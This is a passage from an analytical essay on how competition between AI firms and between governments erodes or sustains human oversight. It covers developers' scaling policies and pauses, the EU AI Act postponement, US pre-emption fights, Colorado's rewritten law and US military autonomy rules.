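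*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats the payoffs as changeable. Firms are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust each other, share the gains from cooperation, lose little when a rival cheats, gain little by cheating and all suffer when things go wrong. Governments can influence several of these conditions without dictating what each company does. For example, liability makes cheating less profitable, and inspections can build trust.

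### What developers promise to do if a rival goes ahead

AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies on when a model needs stronger safeguards. A promise to stop training a dangerous model is a company's own version of a shutdown duty. Some companies also state in their frameworks what happens to their promises if a competitor ignores the danger.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit how far OpenAI could lower its requirements in response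 to a rival, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because doing so would add little to the total risk. It would then acknowledge that risk and urge the US government to regulate.

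In February 2026 the company went further and rewrote the policy. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy set the safeguards required at each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not keep risk acceptable. The new policy separates what Anthropic commits to regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

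The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* justifies the change with the race argument. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive gave TIME the same reason, saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a company statement citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

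Competition was not the only reason, as Anthropic also said in its announcement that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Some of the security Anthropic had in mind for later models may also be more than any single company can achieve. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks blaming competitive pressure is an oversimplification but isn't wrong.

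How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm its old promise was. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The post's author conceded that people could easily have got this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. In the April text, Anthropic commits to delaying development or deployment as needed in two situations:

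- It is about to have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then be able to argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but the duty ends if it loses its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. It must then match or exceed them.

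Neither promise applies when a close rival has weak safeguards. This case is the right-hand column of the two-firm table, where a firm earns 1 by keeping review and 2 by dropping it. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it has not committed to doing so. The first promise may also rarely apply, since Amodei says leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

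After weakening its promise to stop, Anthropic strengthened outside scrutiny somewhat in later revisions. According to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the April version made explicit its freedom to pause whenever it sees fit. A revision later that month gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to approve outside reviewers and request reviews. A May revision changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 has applied since 8 July, according to a more recent list from Anthropic (2026).

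### Whether competition can also raise standards

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that rivalry can improve safety as well as erode it, and calls the improvement a "Race to the Top". Many recruits have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei reports that a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers.

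Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish such frameworks. The frameworks spread without any rule binding all three companies, which counts against the strongest version of the race argument. But publishing a framework demands much less of a company than stopping a training run, and OpenAI's framework makes an exception if rivals are careless.

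Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the effect on recruitment is real but objects that Anthropic pulls its rivals along in both races. By staying at the front to set an example, it also pushes them to build more powerful systems faster. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade-off if the standard at the top is still too low.

Many of Anthropic's rivals say they would like to slow down too. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's September proposal within a day, although two days earlier Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had opposed slowing down. The two-firm table predicts this kind of support, since both firms prefer 3 each to 2 each. A company that is ahead may also want a slowdown to preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,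 notes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei made the proposal, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The race argument suggests that a company would avoid such a delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

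*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when US companies are so close together and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a much smaller effect on capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the group's forecasting model puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The delay is short mainly because Anthropic has not stopped its research. While pretraining waits, staff can keep finding better methods for the model that starts training in January.

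This estimate weakens the delay as evidence against the race argument. If Anthropic loses only a few days of progress, it has not shown that a company can fall far behind its rivals without serious harm. However, days of lost progress are a poor measure of the delay's effect on safety. Anthropic said it wanted the time mainly to improve its security and the new model's alignment before training began. Six weeks of that work could matter even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. The staff transfers and the pause on releases may also set Anthropic back more than the delay itself.

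Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months.

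In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The estimated delay was 37 days for the shorter wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Since both estimates come from the same forecasting model, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

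Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, about a fifth of the 60 to 90 days that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants for everyone. The difference gives a rough idea of how competition affects a company's choices, though part of it may have other causes, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a first step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate.

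*AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the share price had recently been volatile, but it goes against the premise that investors always reward speed. Investors may have thought that the delay would cost little, as the AI Futures Project did, or that a serious accident would cost more.

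### What competition hides from outside reviewers

Competition can also limit what outsiders learn about a company's safeguards. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, extensive access to internal data so it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

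The explanation is plausible, and helping rivals to move faster could make the race more dangerous. But the public has to rely heavily on METR's word, including where METR and the company disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

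Anthropic has since announced that it has met its threshold for AI-driven research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which the company bases this on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. Its promises about highly capable models may therefore soon apply, and Anthropic's own judgement of its rivals will partly determine whether those promises require a delay.

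### Workload at companies that use AI

Human review at companies that use AI often shrinks because the work grows while the number of reviewers stays the same, and companies rarely announce the reduction. Suppose a software engineer spends 40 hours a week checking 80 changes to a program, which allows 30 minutes for each. If AI agents double the number of changes, the engineer has 15 minutes for each, and if they increase it tenfold, three minutes. The company can hire more reviewers, let the changes wait or accept quicker reviews, and a competitor that accepts quicker reviews will release its product first.

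Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found signs of this pressure in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), based on data from more than 10,000 developers. Teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more changes into their programs, but the time spent in review rose by 91%. The teams still reviewed changes, but review had become the bottleneck, which gives managers a reason to cut it.

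People who work with agents approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic studied people using its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had moved from gate to switch. That may be a sensible use of their attention, but an agent's mistake now takes effect unless they notice it in time.

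Some employers set targets that discourage staff from disagreeing with the software. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. For a 20-day stay, that is a margin of less than five hours. UnitedHealth said the tool was only a guide.

None of these cases isolates the effect of rivalry. A company with no competitors would also save money by reviewing less, and people may approve more of an agent's actions because the agent has improved. Rivalry makes the most difference where a company wants to give its reviewers more time but would lose business if it did. A legal minimum review time would help such a company because its competitors would have to meet it too, but the AI Act does not set one.

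## Competition between governments: whether control rules survive until they apply

A legal minimum review time would protect careful companies from careless rivals, but only if a legislature passes one and keeps it. Governments also compete with each other, and one that fears losing investment or technological standing may postpone its rules, narrow them, or override those of its states or regions with national law (pre-emption). Through this regulatory competition, two countries can end up in the same prisoner's dilemma as two firms, with each country loosening its rules because it expects the other to.

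How much a government has to fear from competition with other countries depends on the rule. A developer can escape one country's limit on training AI models by training them in another. It can't escape the EU's AI Act by moving, because the Act covers anyone who sells in the EU. Vendors from California and Berlin must both give an employer in Lyon a way to override their hiring software. But the Lyon employer must also pay a recruiter to supervise the software, while a competitor in Chicago doesn't have to. European companies that use AI may therefore object to the rules as strongly as those that develop it.

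### The Brussels effect

Strict rules can also spread. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies following EU rules worldwide because they want access to the EU's market and a single standard costs them less. According to *The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha, 2025), the EU hoped to benefit from this effect by regulating AI early.

In Smuha's history, rivalry with the United States and China both discouraged and encouraged AI regulation in Europe. In 2018, many people saw those two countries as leading an AI race and Europe as far behind. Industry warned that new laws would widen the gap, and the European Commission relied at first on voluntary ethics guidelines. But the Commission also hoped to make European values a selling point, a "third way" between the American and Chinese approaches, and it proposed the AI Act in 2021.

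The Brussels effect probably works better for human-control duties that vendors build into software than for those that employers must assign to staff. Suppose a vendor has built an override screen for its European customers. Selling a version without the screen elsewhere would save EUR 100,000 a year in customer support but cost EUR 300,000 a year to maintain, so the vendor gives everyone the screen. An employer with offices in Lyon and Chicago has no such reason to treat them alike, since it can pay a recruiter to check the software's rejections in Lyon and save that money in Chicago.

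The design duties in Article 14 should therefore spread beyond Europe more easily than the staffing duties in Article 26. An exported override screen provides only nominal human control over decisions about Chicago's applicants unless staff have the time and authority to use it. Vendors also have less reason to build the screen at all until the European rule applies.

### From "no pause" to a postponement

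The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission said in June 2025 that it was open to a pause if the tools that companies needed to comply were late, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act by two* (2025).

In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a "two-year clock-stop" on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* quotes their warning that the rules threatened industry's ability to use AI "at the scale required by global competition". Alphabet and Meta also urged a delay of years, according to Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with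 timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*.

The Commission refused to pause the AI Act. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). On 22 September another official told members of the European Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not on the table, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). But on 19 November the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws.

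Under the proposal, the Commission could have ended the delay early once technical standards and other tools were ready. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Laura Caroli (2025), who worked on the AI Act for the Parliament, pointed out that this gave companies a reason to slow the standards down. She also criticised the decision to combine the delay with changes that were more disputed. A proposal containing only the new dates might have passed in a couple of months. With the two combined, the original rules would have taken effect, perhaps only for a few months, if the whole package had not passed by 2 August 2026.

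The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), sets fixed dates, so slowing the standards no longer lengthens the delay automatically. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The law firm Cooley gives the old and new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
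| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products under existing safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The postponed duties include human oversight under Article 14. Other laws still protect people in the meantime. For example, an employer that lets software reject applicants must comply with discrimination law and Article 22 of the GDPR.

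For some systems, the delay could become a permanent exemption. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply must comply only if the provider substantially modifies them afterwards. Selling one unit before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. If a vendor launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and does not change its design, it can keep selling that tool without ever complying with Article 14. The postponement gave vendors 16 more months to launch such tools.

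Many exemptions may not last long, because providers update most software often. But the exemptions give providers a reason to avoid major redesigns, including some that would make a system safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

### Duties that the Omnibus narrowed, kept or added

The Omnibus also changed who must provide human oversight and under which law. It moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act's high-risk rules. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028. For other products, the Commission can limit specific duties, including those in Article 14, where existing safety law protects people at least as well. Whether workers lose protection will depend on what the Commission writes. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis by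 nine civil society groups, warns that machinery law deals with physical safety and may not cover software that sets the pace of work or monitors staff.

Lawmakers also softened the duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that people using AI on their behalf knew enough about it. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The separate duty to give overseers of high-risk systems the necessary competence remains, but it takes effect only when the delayed rules do.

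The Commission failed to remove one safeguard, which requires providers that claim the exemption for low-risk tools in listed uses to register those tools in a public database. It proposed dropping this duty, although Caroli noted that registration involved only nine pieces of basic information. Parliament and the member states kept the duty in a simpler form. Outsiders will therefore be able to see which providers claim the exemption, which they cannot do under New York City's law.

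The Omnibus made some rules stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also extended the AI Office's supervision to more systems. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule a year later.

### Whether unfinished standards explain the delay

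The official reasons for the delay, set out in the European Union regulation, are that technical standards were late, national authorities were being set up slowly, and keeping the original date was expected to raise companies' costs too much. Without a finished standard for human oversight, for example, providers could not know what engineering would satisfy an inspector.

Caroli accepts that standards would have helped but points out that they are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. Enforcement authorities are legally necessary, so the member states' lateness in designating them is the stronger reason for a delay. Armangau (2025), in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, quotes the head of a trade body for product assessors, who said that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for doing so. Without these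 authorities, outside assessors could not start work either. But providers of hiring and credit-scoring software assess themselves, so a shortage of assessors doesn't explain why those providers' duties had to wait.

Critics think the EU gave up safeguards to compete. AlgorithmWatch objects that the Commission reopened the law before its most important protections had applied, on weak evidence and without a proper impact assessment. It warns that companies can now treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it, and that the EU risks reinforcing a global race to the bottom. According to Caroli, the Commission justified the lack of an impact assessment by calling its amendments technical, although some of them reopened delicately negotiated political compromises.

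The outcome partly supports each explanation. The companies had asked for a two-year delay to both sets of rules. They got 16 months for listed uses, a year for products, and no delay to the start of the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission had published a code of practice for complying with the general-purpose rules before they took effect, but the high-risk standards were missing. The delays therefore matched the gaps in preparation fairly closely. However, late standards do not explain why the Commission wanted to delete the registration duty or why lawmakers weakened the duty to train staff.

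A delay may also fail to fix the problem that prompted it. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act's main faults are in its design. For example, the same standards are supposed to work for healthcare, policing and education, but one that suits hospitals may mean little to a school. Raposo thinks companies could still be waiting for usable standards when the new date arrives. She also doubts that complicated rules protect people better, since only large companies can afford the lawyers to deal with them.

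### Washington against the states

The US federal government has not passed a comprehensive AI law, but it has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order against such laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that the order affected California most, because California had enacted more AI rules than any other state.

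An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but this one told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules can override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's objection that neither the president nor the commission has this authority.

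ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) found in June that many states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Penalties can reach USD 1 million per violation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, later in the same month as Trump's order. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

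These laws make developers more open about their safeguards, but neither requires a person to review an AI system's decisions about individuals, as Colorado's law did.

### Colorado's law, before and after

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. Like the EU's, it regulated "high-risk" systems in areas such as employment and lending. Developers of these systems and companies that used them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the companies also had to assess the systems' impact every year. People could appeal a harmful decision and have a human review it where technically feasible.

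Colorado's AI Act was due to apply in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. In April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department joined the case, the first time the federal government had tried to strike down a state AI law. A court paused enforcement that month, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). On 14 May, before any court had ruled on whether the law was valid, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189.

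Colorado's new AI law applies from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the law drops the earlier act's duty of care and annual assessments. Companies must still tell people when a covered system helps make an important decision about them, and must explain the system's role within 30 days of an adverse decision. The attorney general can seek up to USD 20,000 per violation, but until the end of the decade companies will usually get a chance to fix a violation first.

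Colorado's rewritten law still provides for human review. Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement of Its Landmark AI* describes it as "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which a person can request after an adverse decision. If the hiring example took place in Colorado, the applicant in 212th place would learn about the software and could ask a person to reconsider the rejection. That might help more than having a recruiter confirm hundreds of rejections at once, because the reviewer would start from a specific complaint.

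However, Addicting Info notes that companies must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 people a year, one in ten asks for a review, and each review takes half an hour. The reviews would take 1,000 hours of staff time a year. If the lender's competitors offer no reviews, it could argue that this expense is unreasonable. The old test was whether review was technically possible, but the new one depends partly on cost, and competition can affect what cost seems reasonable. The state must now write detailed rules under the law, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, and these could narrow the exception.

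It is hard to tell how much the federal lawsuit contributed to the repeal. The governor signed the new law only weeks after the Justice Department joined the case. But industry had criticised the original law for two years, and legislators had postponed it before the lawsuit began.

### What Congress may do next

Congress could override state laws with far more certainty than the president can. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill to do so. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would impose federal duties on large developers and ban state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

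Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act concerns these subjects. The bill would preserve state rules for companies that use AI, so Colorado's human review requirement would probably survive.

In November Trahan went further and proposed making the federal law a floor, which would let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill does not make clear who would decide whether a state law is stricter. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, which makes a floor more likely than it was in June, although Trump could veto a bill.

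Trump's position has shifted. In early November 2026 he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The remarks are compatible if "guardrails" means light rules, but the condition about China is a clear case of regulatory competition, because it would make the level of safety the United States requires depend on a rival's progress.

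### American pressure on European enforcement

The United States has also put pressure on the EU. Vice President JD Vance criticised its "excessive" regulation in February 2025. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. In December, the Commission fined X EUR 120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US government then barred Thierry Breton, who had championed the law as an EU commissioner, from entering the country.

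These measures were mostly about online platforms and taxes, and they are weak evidence that Washington caused the AI Act's delay. European manufacturers wanted a delay for their own reasons. If American pressure had been decisive, the rules on general-purpose models would have been the obvious ones to postpone, since the leading developers are mostly American, but those rules took effect on time. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Google and Amazon, also wanted the EU to raise the computing threshold above which a model faces the strictest duties, but the Omnibus did not change the threshold.

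The EU is now seeking a global agreement on AI to escape this competition. Brussels has renewed its push since the US midterm elections, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, is working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. An agreement could reassure each government that it would not be alone in having strict rules, but only if countries could check that the others were complying.

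### Which rules lasted

Governments were more willing to keep or add rules that bind a few large developers, such as SB 53, or that ban a specific harm, such as fake sexual images. They delayed or cut rules that require thousands of ordinary companies to change how they make decisions. Rules requiring human oversight of hiring and lending are of this second type, and their costs fall on many firms that can lobby against them. Besides fear of competition, the difference could also come from how much preparation the rules require, since publishing a safety framework takes much less than meeting technical standards that nobody has finished.

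The postponed rule is still law, and the Commission is still preparing for it. It is collecting comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers will have to complete. But Colorado also postponed its law, then replaced it 47 days before it was due to apply.

The EU's rules may face a similar risk. *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, from the Jacques Delors Centre, reports that the Commission plans a wider "digital fitness check" of its technology laws for the first quarter of 2027, which could lead to further amendments before December. If the standards are ready by then and lawmakers keep the date, the official explanation that the first delay was due to a lack of preparation will look stronger. A second delay would be much harder to explain that way if the standards were already finished.

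## Military AI: human-judgement rules in wartime

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Human control over military AI therefore depends on the laws of war, each government's own policy and its contracts with suppliers.

War puts more pressure on human-judgement rules than commercial competition does. According to the race argument, a firm that keeps human review may lose customers to a rival that drops it, while an army whose review makes it decide too slowly may lose soldiers or the war. No regulator can fine both sides, and secrecy keeps out most of the inspectors, journalists and claimants who sometimes catch companies breaking the rules. However, armies have their own reasons to want human control, since a weapon that picks the wrong target can kill their own soldiers.

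### Meaningful control and appropriate judgement

Many governments and campaigners want a rule requiring people to keep "meaningful human control" over weapons. The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase into the debate in 2013, but no treaty defines it. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes proposed that such control requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and someone who is accountable. An officer who approves a strike on a building without knowing what is inside would not have meaningful control, even if the strike could not happen without that approval.

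The United States uses a different standard. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires the military to design weapons with autonomous functions so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

People can exercise judgement well before a weapon finds its target. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any radar that transmits inside a ten-kilometre square during the next hour. The commander has judged that any radar there is a lawful target, though nobody picks the one the drone hits. That might be an appropriate level of judgement under the directive. Someone applying Roff and Moyes's definition would also ask how reliably the drone recognises a radar, and whether anyone could call it off if an ambulance stopped next to the radar.

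The US government told the UN in 2018 that no fixed level of human judgement would suit every weapon and situation. But the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic objects that neither the 2023 directive nor its predecessor makes clear what level is appropriate. This makes it hard to tell when anyone has broken the rule.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

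Both kinds must allow for human judgement and pass realistic tests. If they cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, they must stop or ask for further instructions. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research at the first review and the one for acquisition at the second. Some weapons do not need these reviews:

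- semi-autonomous weapons;
- systems that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by attacking objects such as incoming missiles under an operator's supervision;
- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, which could include some jammers.

Adding a human can therefore take a system outside part of the directive, as it can with New York City's hiring law. A drone that can choose its own targets needs six approvals, but one whose operator chooses them needs none. The directive leaves a smaller gap than the hiring law because its standards for testing and human judgement still apply.

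Outsiders cannot easily tell how the reviews work in practice. In 2019, seven years after the directive's first version, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. The military may not have proposed any weapon that needed review, or officials may have waived the requirement. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about later cases, the Pentagon said it could not comment on reviews of particular weapons. The Harvard clinic says the directive also does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

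### Who can waive or rewrite the directive

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", which the directive does not define. The waiver does not cover the separate requirements for testing and human judgement. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has since required the department to tell the defence committees about a waiver within 30 days, including its reasons, the weapon involved and how long the waiver will last. The committees would learn about a waiver only after the department had granted it, and the requirement gives them no veto.

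The department can also change the directive itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI "apparently" removed the requirement for appropriate human judgement. But in March, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still described the directive's requirements as current policy.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have been made public by early December. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action. This is closer to a power to override than a duty to approve each strike.

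A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that if an American weapon kills civilians in an allied country, that country may close its bases or airspace to US forces, and that an enemy might therefore trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident.

Congress may write the standard into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee's draft of the annual defence bill that would spell out what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and stop it, and the military would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses, and ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Republicans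 on the committee accepted the text, which largely followed a Democratic bill.

If the draft became law, no defence secretary could remove these requirements by rewriting a directive. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office that would test the weapons by two-thirds. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The Pentagon has begun organising an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

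### The military case for speed

Sometimes a person cannot approve each shot in time. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and comes into view 30 kilometres away reaches a ship in 100 seconds. If ten arrive together, an operator who must approve each interception has ten seconds for each. The directive's exemption for defensive systems allows the operator to supervise and intervene instead, which Baum and Laux call a switch, as opposed to a gate. Since these systems are allowed to attack only objects, an error is less likely to kill someone than an error by a weapon aimed at people.

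The argument for using machines in planned strikes is that they can save time on work that needs little judgement. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, as saying that before such software, staff spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

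A military can use the time that software saves to think longer about each target or to handle more targets. Suppose an analyst needs 100 minutes for each target, 97 to gather data and three to think. If software cuts the gathering to seven minutes, the analyst can spend 93 minutes thinking about one target, or handle ten targets in the same 100 minutes with three minutes of thought for each. The first use improves human judgement. The second increases firepower, and in war there is strong pressure to choose it.

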